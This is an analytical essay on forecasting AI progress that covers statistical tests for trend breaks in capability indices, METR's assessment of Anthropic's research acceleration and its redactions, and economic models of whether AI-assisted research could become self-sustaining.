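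Even thresholds that allow for the search can fail on AI scores. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when a series changes slowly from one value to the next or when the noise is uneven. AI scores probably have both problems. Successive models often share training data and methods, so if one scores above the trend, the next is likely to as well. The noise is uneven because some models have been scored on more informative tests than others. For example, GPT-4's 90% interval on the ECI is more than three times as wide as o1's. O'Reilly and Whelan got better results by simulating the thresholds in a way that preserves uneven noise.

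### Which models are on the chart

Most trend lines include only models that set a record when they came out, which discards a lot of information. For example, o1 held the ECI record from December 2024 until the end of March 2025, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February with a score less than a point lower, doesn't appear on the line.

Records also rise when developers test more models. Suppose that ten models have the same true ability and each score has a random error of 1.5 points. The best score among the ten will be about 1.5 points higher, on average, than the best of two. If releases rise from two a quarter to ten, the record line jumps by that amount even though no model is better.

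More frequent releases can have a similar effect even without random error. If developers improve their models by 14 points a year and release a new model every six months, the public record lags behind their best work by an average of three months, or 3.5 points. With a release every two months, the average lag falls to one month, or about 1.2 points. The change of schedule therefore adds a one-time gain of about 2.3 points to the public record, which could be mistaken for the start of an acceleration.

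Epoch AI checked for these problems by analysing four versions of the data. The first included only records, and the second included the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two converted the records to daily values, one by holding each record until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between them. The main conclusions held in all four, so neither the use of records nor a faster release schedule seems to explain the 2024 acceleration.

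The starting date can matter even more. In the data for the first analysis, GPT-4 scored 125.8 points in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024, one day after the breakpoint. A line joining these two points rises about 1.4 points a year, which would mean that progress sped up elevenfold after the break. Starting in December 2021 instead gives 8.3 points a year and a speed-up of less than twofold. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it came out, so a line that starts there looks flat at first. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions hold without the models from before 2023, but the apparent size of the break depends on them.

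The choice of models also affects trends in compute. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year at the frontier since 2018 and about fivefold a year for the leading language models. For all notable language models, growth had been as fast as ninefold a year. Someone who compared an early figure for one group with a later figure for another could mistake the difference between the groups for a break in the trend.

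Changing the tests can also produce a false break, as METR's revision of its task set showed. The safest remedy is to score old and new models on the same tests and refit the whole trend line.

### How many models it takes

The error in a slope depends on the scatter of the scores, the number of models and the length of time they cover. If n models are spread evenly over T years and their scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the slope is about

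σ √(12/n) / T

The 12 comes from the variance of dates spread evenly over a period T, which is T²/12. Halving the error takes either four times as many models or twice the period, so waiting is more effective than testing extra models.

Suppose the ECI speeds up from 15 to 30 points a year, and the scatter around the trend line, σ, is 1.5 points (for records since September 2024 it is about 1.2). With eight models released over three months, the standard error of the slope is 1.5 × √1.5 / 0.25, or about 7.3 points a year, so the increase of 15 is about two standard errors. If the eight models are spread over a year, the standard error falls to 1.8 points a year, and the increase is about eight standard errors.

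Eight models in three months is optimistic if we count only those that set a record, because just seven or eight a year have done so. The last column of the table uses that slower pace. The formula is approximate for so few models.

| Time since the break | 15-point rise in standard errors, with 8 models | The same, with records only (8 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 2.9 |
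| 12 months | 8.2 | 8.2 |

These figures assume that forecasters know the old slope exactly and the date of the break, and that each model's error is independent. If forecasters have to search for the date, two standard errors is far too low a threshold. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, eight models carry about as much information as three independent ones. The rise then falls from 2.0 to 1.2 standard errors after three months, and from 8.2 to 4.7 after a year. A doubling of the rate on the ECI should therefore be clear after a year, but claiming one after three months would be mostly guesswork.

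### The wall of late 2024

Forecasters can also raise false alarms about a slowdown. In November 2024, several news outlets reported that scaling had "hit a wall" and that OpenAI and other leading developers were getting less improvement than they had expected from larger pre-training runs.

The reports concerned pre-training, but many readers took them to mean that AI progress as a whole was stalling. The scores Epoch AI has published since then show that it continued. In mid-November, the ECI record was 136.6, set two months earlier. On 17 December, o1 raised it to 142.7, and by August 2025 GPT-5 had reached 150.

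The narrower claim about pre-training is harder to judge. Models that don't reason at length are the best guide to it, and their top score rose from 134.3 in October 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025. That is more than 9 points a year, compared with 6 over the longer run. The rise shows no sign of a wall, but the scores' 90% intervals overlap, so four months of data couldn't have ruled one out. The developers may also have been right that larger runs fell short of their hopes. Even so, overall progress needn't slow if developers can switch to another method, and they already had reasoning models.

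A year earlier, the index had given better reason to suspect a stall. Its record score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. An observer could reasonably have concluded then that progress had stopped, but it soon sped up.

Warnings of a downward break have continued. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's horizons, with one component for base models and another for reasoning. In its best fit, growth from base models began to slow just after the first reasoning model came out, and growth from reasoning was about to slow too. But the paper assumes that progress levels off unless there is a major breakthrough, so the data can only affect the estimate of when. The early part of an S-shaped curve is also almost identical to an exponential. The paper tests how well its curves fit past data, which is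 easier than predicting later models. In November 2026, nine months after the paper appeared, METR estimated that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months.

### A checklist fixed in advance

The best protection against these mistakes is to write down what would count as a break before the data arrive. The thresholds below are suggestions based on the error sizes above.

| Measure | No break | Downward break | Upward break |
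|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training run, July 2025 to July 2027 | about 5 times a year | under 2.2 times a year | over 11 times a year |
| Text saved by a new training method, tested at 10 billion and at 1 trillion tokens | same percentage at both sizes | saving shrinks at the larger size | saving grows at the larger size |
| ECI, over 12 months | about 14 points | under 8 points | over 20 points |

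The range for compute is wide because outsiders have to estimate how much each training run used. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute at about 6 × 10^25 operations, with an interval from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third of that estimate to three times it. If the estimates at the start and end of a two-year period are both that uncertain, growth of 5 times a year could appear as anything from 2.2 to 11 times a year. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run by July 2027 would have to use less than about 2.4 × 10^27 operations or more than about 6 × 10^28 to count as a break.

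Data efficiency means how little text a method needs to reach a given loss. A method that halves the text needed at every size produces a level shift. If it halves the text at 10 billion tokens but needs only a quarter at 1 trillion, it has improved the exponent in the scaling law. In the refitted Chinchilla equation, that would raise β from 0.37 to about 0.42. If the advantage shrank with size instead, results from small experiments wouldn't carry over to large models. Outsiders can make this comparison across sizes only for openly published methods.

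Compute efficiency would be a poor substitute, because estimates of it vary too much to reveal a break. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, so a doubling of the true rate would be undetectable.

For the ECI, the standard error of the yearly rate is about 1.8 points when estimated from eight models over the coming year, and 0.8 for the trend since September 2024. The combined error is about 2, so the thresholds lie three standard errors from the present rate of 14 points a year. The eight models should be the developers' main releases, whether or not they set records, because a slowdown might not produce eight records. If a developer is holding back its best models, as Anthropic now is, a low figure can't count as a downward break.

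A benchmark break should also pass four further checks:

- The result holds when every model is scored on the same set of tests.
- It holds after removing any single model, and in all four of the ways Epoch AI prepared its data.
- If anyone searched for the date, fewer than 5% of simulated trends without a break produce a result as strong.
- The change also appears in work that people have to judge, such as designing a useful experiment.

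Forecasters should apply the checklist once, at the end of the year. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every month, has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The chance is lower in practice because each month's data overlap with the last.

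## Whether progress sped up again in 2025 and 2026

The evidence for a second acceleration comes mostly from one company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's earlier models. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until the autumn of 2025.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI, which also covers internal benchmarks and unreleased models. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the new slope is 1.9 or 4.3 times the old one, depending on which model the new trend line starts from. If it starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the line rises about 29 points a year, which gives the lower estimate. If it starts from a later model, the line covers the same jump of roughly 8 points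 in fewer months, which gives the higher one.

The apparent speed-up may also be a one-time jump from moving to larger models, after which progress might return to a slower pace. Leaks suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, called Capybara, which were larger than the Opus models. The article's guess is that training took around 10^27 operations, which is close to the industry's long-run trend but could be above Anthropic's own. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to public ones, in which case the AECI overstates the jump.

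### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores weren't enough to settle the question, but Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it could use Anthropic's models for free.

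In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, past estimates of algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

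METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's gain equals the gain from October 2023 to October 2025. METR's overall judgement, which draws on non-public evidence, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR presents this as the majority view of its team, some of whom disagreed.

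| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

The second and third rows come from Bot Mutiny's summary. They matter because the 95% interval covers only the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis. When the method varies too, the low end is 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration.

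METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated what Anthropic's earlier models could do, in which case part of the later rise is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading and 1.9 a better guide than 1.4.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. By a rough calculation, training compute would have to grow 75-fold a year to double the index's pace, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grows only fourfold a year. The calculation assumes that the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, which grows about 15-fold a year. Doubling the pace would then take growth of 15 × 15, or 225-fold, a year. Efficiency would still supply a factor of three,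 leaving a factor of 75 for training compute.

However, the same calculation makes the finding harder to believe. If compute still grows fivefold a year, efficiency has to grow 45-fold instead of threefold, which is about three and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, so the real requirement may be somewhat lower, though still large. METR, in the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably.

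### A jump, a steeper slope or both

If Mythos Preview was a one-time gain, Anthropic's later models should have improved at the old rate. The public models alone are consistent with this, as thezvi concedes, but the internal models make it much less plausible because they continue the steep rise after Mythos Preview. The estimated speed-up was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the document that accompanies a new model), and including the recent internal models raises it to about 1.9.

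The chart shows three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express. They add less independent evidence than three new models normally would. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date on the chart with a public model and score within 1.6 to 1.7 points of it, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. Each pair probably shares its pre-training, so a lucky result in pre-training would raise both scores. The new evidence therefore depends heavily on Model 4, which nobody outside Anthropic can test.

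A jump combined with a moderate change of slope also fits well. dprkay redrew METR's chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and let the line jump at Mythos Preview. The slope after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new slope begins ten weeks later to give Anthropic's researchers time to benefit from using the model.

This delay matters to the argument about causes because a new model can't speed up the training of models that are already nearly finished, and researchers need time to learn to use it. If AI assistance caused the steeper slope straight after Mythos Preview, that assistance must have come from earlier models. dprkay therefore thinks the version without the ten-week delay works only if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, not Mythos Preview.

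The slope also depends on the model family. dprkay gets 34.8 points a year for the models outside the Mythos line, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. At those rates, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so the steeper slope can't last unless the Mythos line steepens too. Anthropic can train smaller models on a larger model's answers, which would let the smaller models catch up quickly for a while.

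The readings differ most in their predictions for the coming year. An AECI slope of 29 points a year, 1.9 times the old rate, implies an old rate of about 15 points a year.

| Reading of 2026 | Expected AECI gain over the next year |
|---|---|
| A jump only, then the old pace | about 15 points |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | about 25 points |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old pace | about 29 points |

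With eight models over a year and the same scatter as on Epoch AI's index, the standard error is again roughly 1.8 points. One more year of data would easily distinguish the first reading from the other two. The second and third would still be only about two standard errors apart, so forecasters may never find out how much of 2026's rise was a jump, though they can narrow the range. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one, but allows that the whole pattern could be noise.

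### Why the public frontier still looks straight

Epoch AI's public index shows no second speed-up. The record score has risen about 16 points a year since August 2025, close to the rate since late 2024 and below the 20 points a year that the checklist in the previous section requires for an upward break.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes that began in 2024, explains how this can be true while Anthropic speeds up. Each of the two companies has had one break, in which its pace roughly doubled. OpenAI's came in 2024 and carried it into the lead, so its trend became the frontier's trend. Anthropic's came in late 2025, when it was behind. A company that is catching up doesn't move the record, however fast it improves.

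The public scores in earlier sections allow a rough check, using each company's best-known models as endpoints.

| Company and period | ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 to November 2025 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5) | 130 to 150 | 14 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 to June 2026 (Opus 4.5 to Fable 5) | 150 to 162.5 | 23 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to September 2026 (GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra) | 150 to 167 | 16 |

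Anthropic's pace rose about 1.7-fold on an index that it doesn't control, which is some evidence that the AECI's internal benchmarks didn't create the acceleration. But this figure compares single models, and the 90% interval for Fable 5's score alone means the increase could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.1-fold. Fable 5 is also a larger kind of model than Opus 4.5, so the comparison is no better than the AECI at distinguishing a one-time jump from a faster trend.

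Anthropic used its faster growth to catch up with OpenAI. In late 2025, Opus 4.5 was about 5 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. By June 2026, Fable 5 had matched OpenAI's best model, and GPT-6 Astra then set a new record in September. If Anthropic keeps its pace and takes a clear lead, the public frontier should start to rise faster, though the company's halt on general releases could hide that acceleration for some time.

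A combined line can also accelerate when no single company does. In the accelerating revenue total that Todd plotted, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does. Seeing this requires a separate line for each company, as it did on the capability chart, where the combined line hid one company's acceleration.

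### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026 comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It reached the figure partly by ruling out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Staff interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, although METR found the staff's reports of their own productivity hard to interpret. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

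If so, the cause changed while the trend line stayed almost straight. That is possible, but it requires some lucky timing, since the first boost had to fade or level off about as fast as AI's contribution grew.

nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause. OpenAI sped up in 2024 when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and nobody credits AI assistance for that, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's later break looks similar in size and shape, so it may be the same one-time change arriving late. Anthropic had sold a reasoning model since February 2025, so for this to work, it must have scaled up the method only months afterwards.

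METR's finding on compute doesn't rule this out, because a developer can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute any faster. METR had compute figures for separate areas and could have noticed such a shift, but readers can't see how it weighed the possibility.

If Anthropic sped up because it switched late to reasoning models, it should stay at its new pace, roughly as the public frontier did after 2024, following OpenAI's switch. If AI assistance is the main cause, its pace should keep rising as models improve. METR lists signs that some growth rates have recently increased again, but the public can't check those either.

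Hiring is another possible explanation for the faster pace. As dprkay notes, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. Because explanations like these remain open, METR's 80% is best read as an informed guess. There is better evidence that the pace rose than there is for the cause.

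### Anthropic's own account

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

METR could compare the public report with the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the company was to 2. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall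 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The factor of 2 in these arguments differs slightly from METR's headline figure. That figure compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace before October 2025, whereas Anthropic's claim compares its current pace with what it would be without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Anthropic could then truthfully say "not yet by a factor of 2" even though its pace had doubled.

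But AI was already helping a little before October 2025. If it accounted for a fifth of the earlier pace, progress without any AI would now be 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and the factor would be exactly 2. Whether Anthropic is above or below the line therefore depends on small changes in guesses that nobody can make precisely.

Anthropic still held in November that it was below its threshold for AI research. Within days of METR's assessment, it released Claude Mythos 5.2, a variant of Model 3, with a system card that did not treat the model as crossing that threshold. thezvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody who had read METR's report could be confident that the model was below the threshold. The objection to that confidence is fair, but METR's latest estimate reflects Model 4, and the version of Model 3 that METR examined was stronger at AI research than the released one. Ajeya Cotra, who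 works at METR, takes the assessment and Anthropic's policy to imply that the company has already passed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

### How far to trust redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages and writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can dispute the AECI chart, as dprkay did, but they can't check what METR says about training compute or AI's share of the acceleration.

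Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. But publication would have let other specialists test those interpretations, and METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

METR has reason to be lenient, because it could lose access to AI companies if it criticizes them harshly. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

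METR doesn't seem to have been lenient with Anthropic so far. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't support the report's conclusion, though METR agreed with it on other grounds. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's team also hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, which makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous data.

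It is harder to say whether Anthropic would want the figures to be high or low. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But a higher figure would put the company over its own safety threshold, and METR found that Anthropic's August report had erred on the low side. Anthropic also redacted at least one explanation that competes with AI assistance, and redactions can bias the public evidence even if every remaining number is correct.

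ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. That is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold how quickly they are improving.

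McCandlish also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a separate essay from that month, proposed that legislation set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. A speed limit requires a measurement that outsiders can verify. Anthropic could provide part of that measurement by publishing its models' success rates on real internal tasks, as OpenAI has done, and such figures would reveal little about how it trains its models. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data of that quality.

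## Whether faster AI research feeds on itself

If AI is the main reason that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, the acceleration could keep itself going, because each better model would help researchers build the next one sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this help has grown. Until 2023 the company's staff wrote their own code. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and since 2025 they have used agents that can write entire files.

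This feedback loop could also weaken, because researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

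(dA/dt)/A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of the software, measured by how little compute it needs to reach a given capability. If the compute needed halves, A doubles. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A. R is research input, which combines the work of people and AI agents with the compute for experiments. The constant θ sets the overall speed, and λ sets how much faster software improves when research input rises. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, improvements have become so much harder to find that steady progress has required ever more research.

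Suppose AI does all the research, and making software twice as good doubles the research input, for instance because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Then R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, an r of 1.4 makes that factor 2^(−0.4), or 0.76, and an r of 0.7 makes it 2^(0.3), or 1.23. The table compares these paths if the first doubling takes 12 months.

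| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9 months | 4 months | 37 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 15 months | 28 months | 95 months |

At r = 1.4, infinitely many doublings would take just under 50 months. Software can't become infinitely good in four years, so the model must fail at some point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that end when a bottleneck takes over. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the program's efficiency.

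Forecasters can estimate r from past data. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research input must exactly offset the growing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research input (R), with both rates measured in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both quantities have roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1, right on the boundary.

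Their paper also lists other published estimates of efficiency growth, which imply values of r from 0.4 to 2.1 if research input triples each year. An estimate of 1.5 times a year for small models implies 0.4. Estimates of 2.5 times a year for pre-training at frontier scale and 3.5 times a year for all stages of training imply 0.8 and 1.1, and another of 10 times a year implies 2.1. This range is too wide to show from past data whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

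### Why progress speeds up less than researchers do

People still do much of the research, and AI speeds up parts of their work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes how the work AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold. The project then takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, which makes the researcher about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, and the researcher would be only five times as fast.

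Researchers can get around part of this limit by changing how they work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if coding used to take half of their time, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, their code output could at most have doubled. They must therefore have found uses for far more code per project. Using a standard economic model in which these proportions can change, Kwa estimates that the labour uplift, the factor by which AI makes a researcher more productive, is √8, or about 2.8.

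The uplift falls to 2.3–2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code. AI may also write longer code for the same job, and a rough correction lowers the range to 1.8–2.1. Kwa, who works at METR, estimates the uplift at about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. He also describes METR staff using AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing a project's dependencies. This adds to the amount of code but hardly speeds up the research.

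Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't provide more of it. Ryan Greenblatt estimates the effect of this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By labour uplift he means something demanding. An uplift of 4 would make AI as useful to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings. His rough formula is

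software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With four times the labour and the same compute, software improves 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But he thinks better software accounts for only about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. Overall progress would therefore be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about 5.3 times as much labour.

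Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, a fourfold labour uplift would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 or 2.1 respectively. Anthropic said in April that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would mean about 40 if the observed figure was 4. Greenblatt doubts that so large an uplift is needed. By his formula, an uplift of 40 would speed up progress more than fivefold.

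The same formula casts doubt on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting this compute separately cuts AI's share to less than half. For instance, if labour and experimental compute both double, software progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different input from experimental compute.

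A forecast needs to separate AI's contribution from that of the extra compute, because Anthropic has to keep paying for that compute and may not always be able to. This is true even though one could credit AI with the whole gain, since AI made the extra compute worth buying.

### What researchers have measured

METR has run two experiments on whether AI makes programmers faster. In early 2025, it had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks allowed AI. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

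METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results the following February.

| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the second set of results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the keenest AI users declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task took.

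Most of these problems would make AI look less useful than it is, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools. But developers in that trial also misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

Anthropic's figures for its staff's productivity gains are self-reported. In spring 2026, staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The Indian Express reports that by October the average was about 12 times for users of the most capable internal model, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and an individual's gain is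 not the same as a gain for the whole company.

In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because the extra tasks people finish with AI may matter less. These workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Greenblatt's formula can be used to compare the estimates for Anthropic with METR's finding that its pace has doubled. The table assumes that compute keeps growing as before.

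| Estimate | Labour uplift | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own guess, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 times as fast |
| Kwa's estimate, July 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | 4 | 1.75 times |
| Needed to double the pace | 5.3 | 2 times |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 times |

A true uplift of 12 would have made Anthropic's progress almost three times as fast, at the top of METR's range. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, as METR guesses, the uplift was about 4.2. The October answers therefore look too high by a factor of two or three, unless they describe only the tasks for which staff choose to use AI.

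Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of this work in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is not an independent measurement.

The index is also hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Claude does help with the rest, so the true figure could be much higher. But if Claude took over the easy work first, the index could rise quickly while the pace of progress hardly changed.

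In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging apples. A contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible offers some evidence for this. People have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR roughly estimates that each 1% gain took them about 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The test started from software that people had already improved many times, so few easy improvements remained.

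### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if staff and compute stop growing. Automating all the research would not guarantee this, because the loop would still slow down if r were below 1. Equally, the loop could sustain itself while people still did part of the work, if r were high enough. Their condition is

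r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional gain in research input for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on the natural log scale). With r = 1, u has to exceed about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

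They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If AI now makes them four times as productive, the gain per point is 4^(1/16), or 1.09. The strength of the loop is then a little below 0.6, and the threshold is 1. The fourfold figure is also a self-reported gain in labour productivity. If Greenblatt is right that it makes software progress only 2.15 times as fast, the gain is 5% per point and the strength is about 0.3.

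The later self-reports also leave the loop below the threshold. Staff doubled their estimate from 6 to 12 in perhaps three or four months. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year on its own index, its models would have gained 7 to 10 points in that time. Even taken at face value, the staff estimate rose only 7% to 10% per index point.

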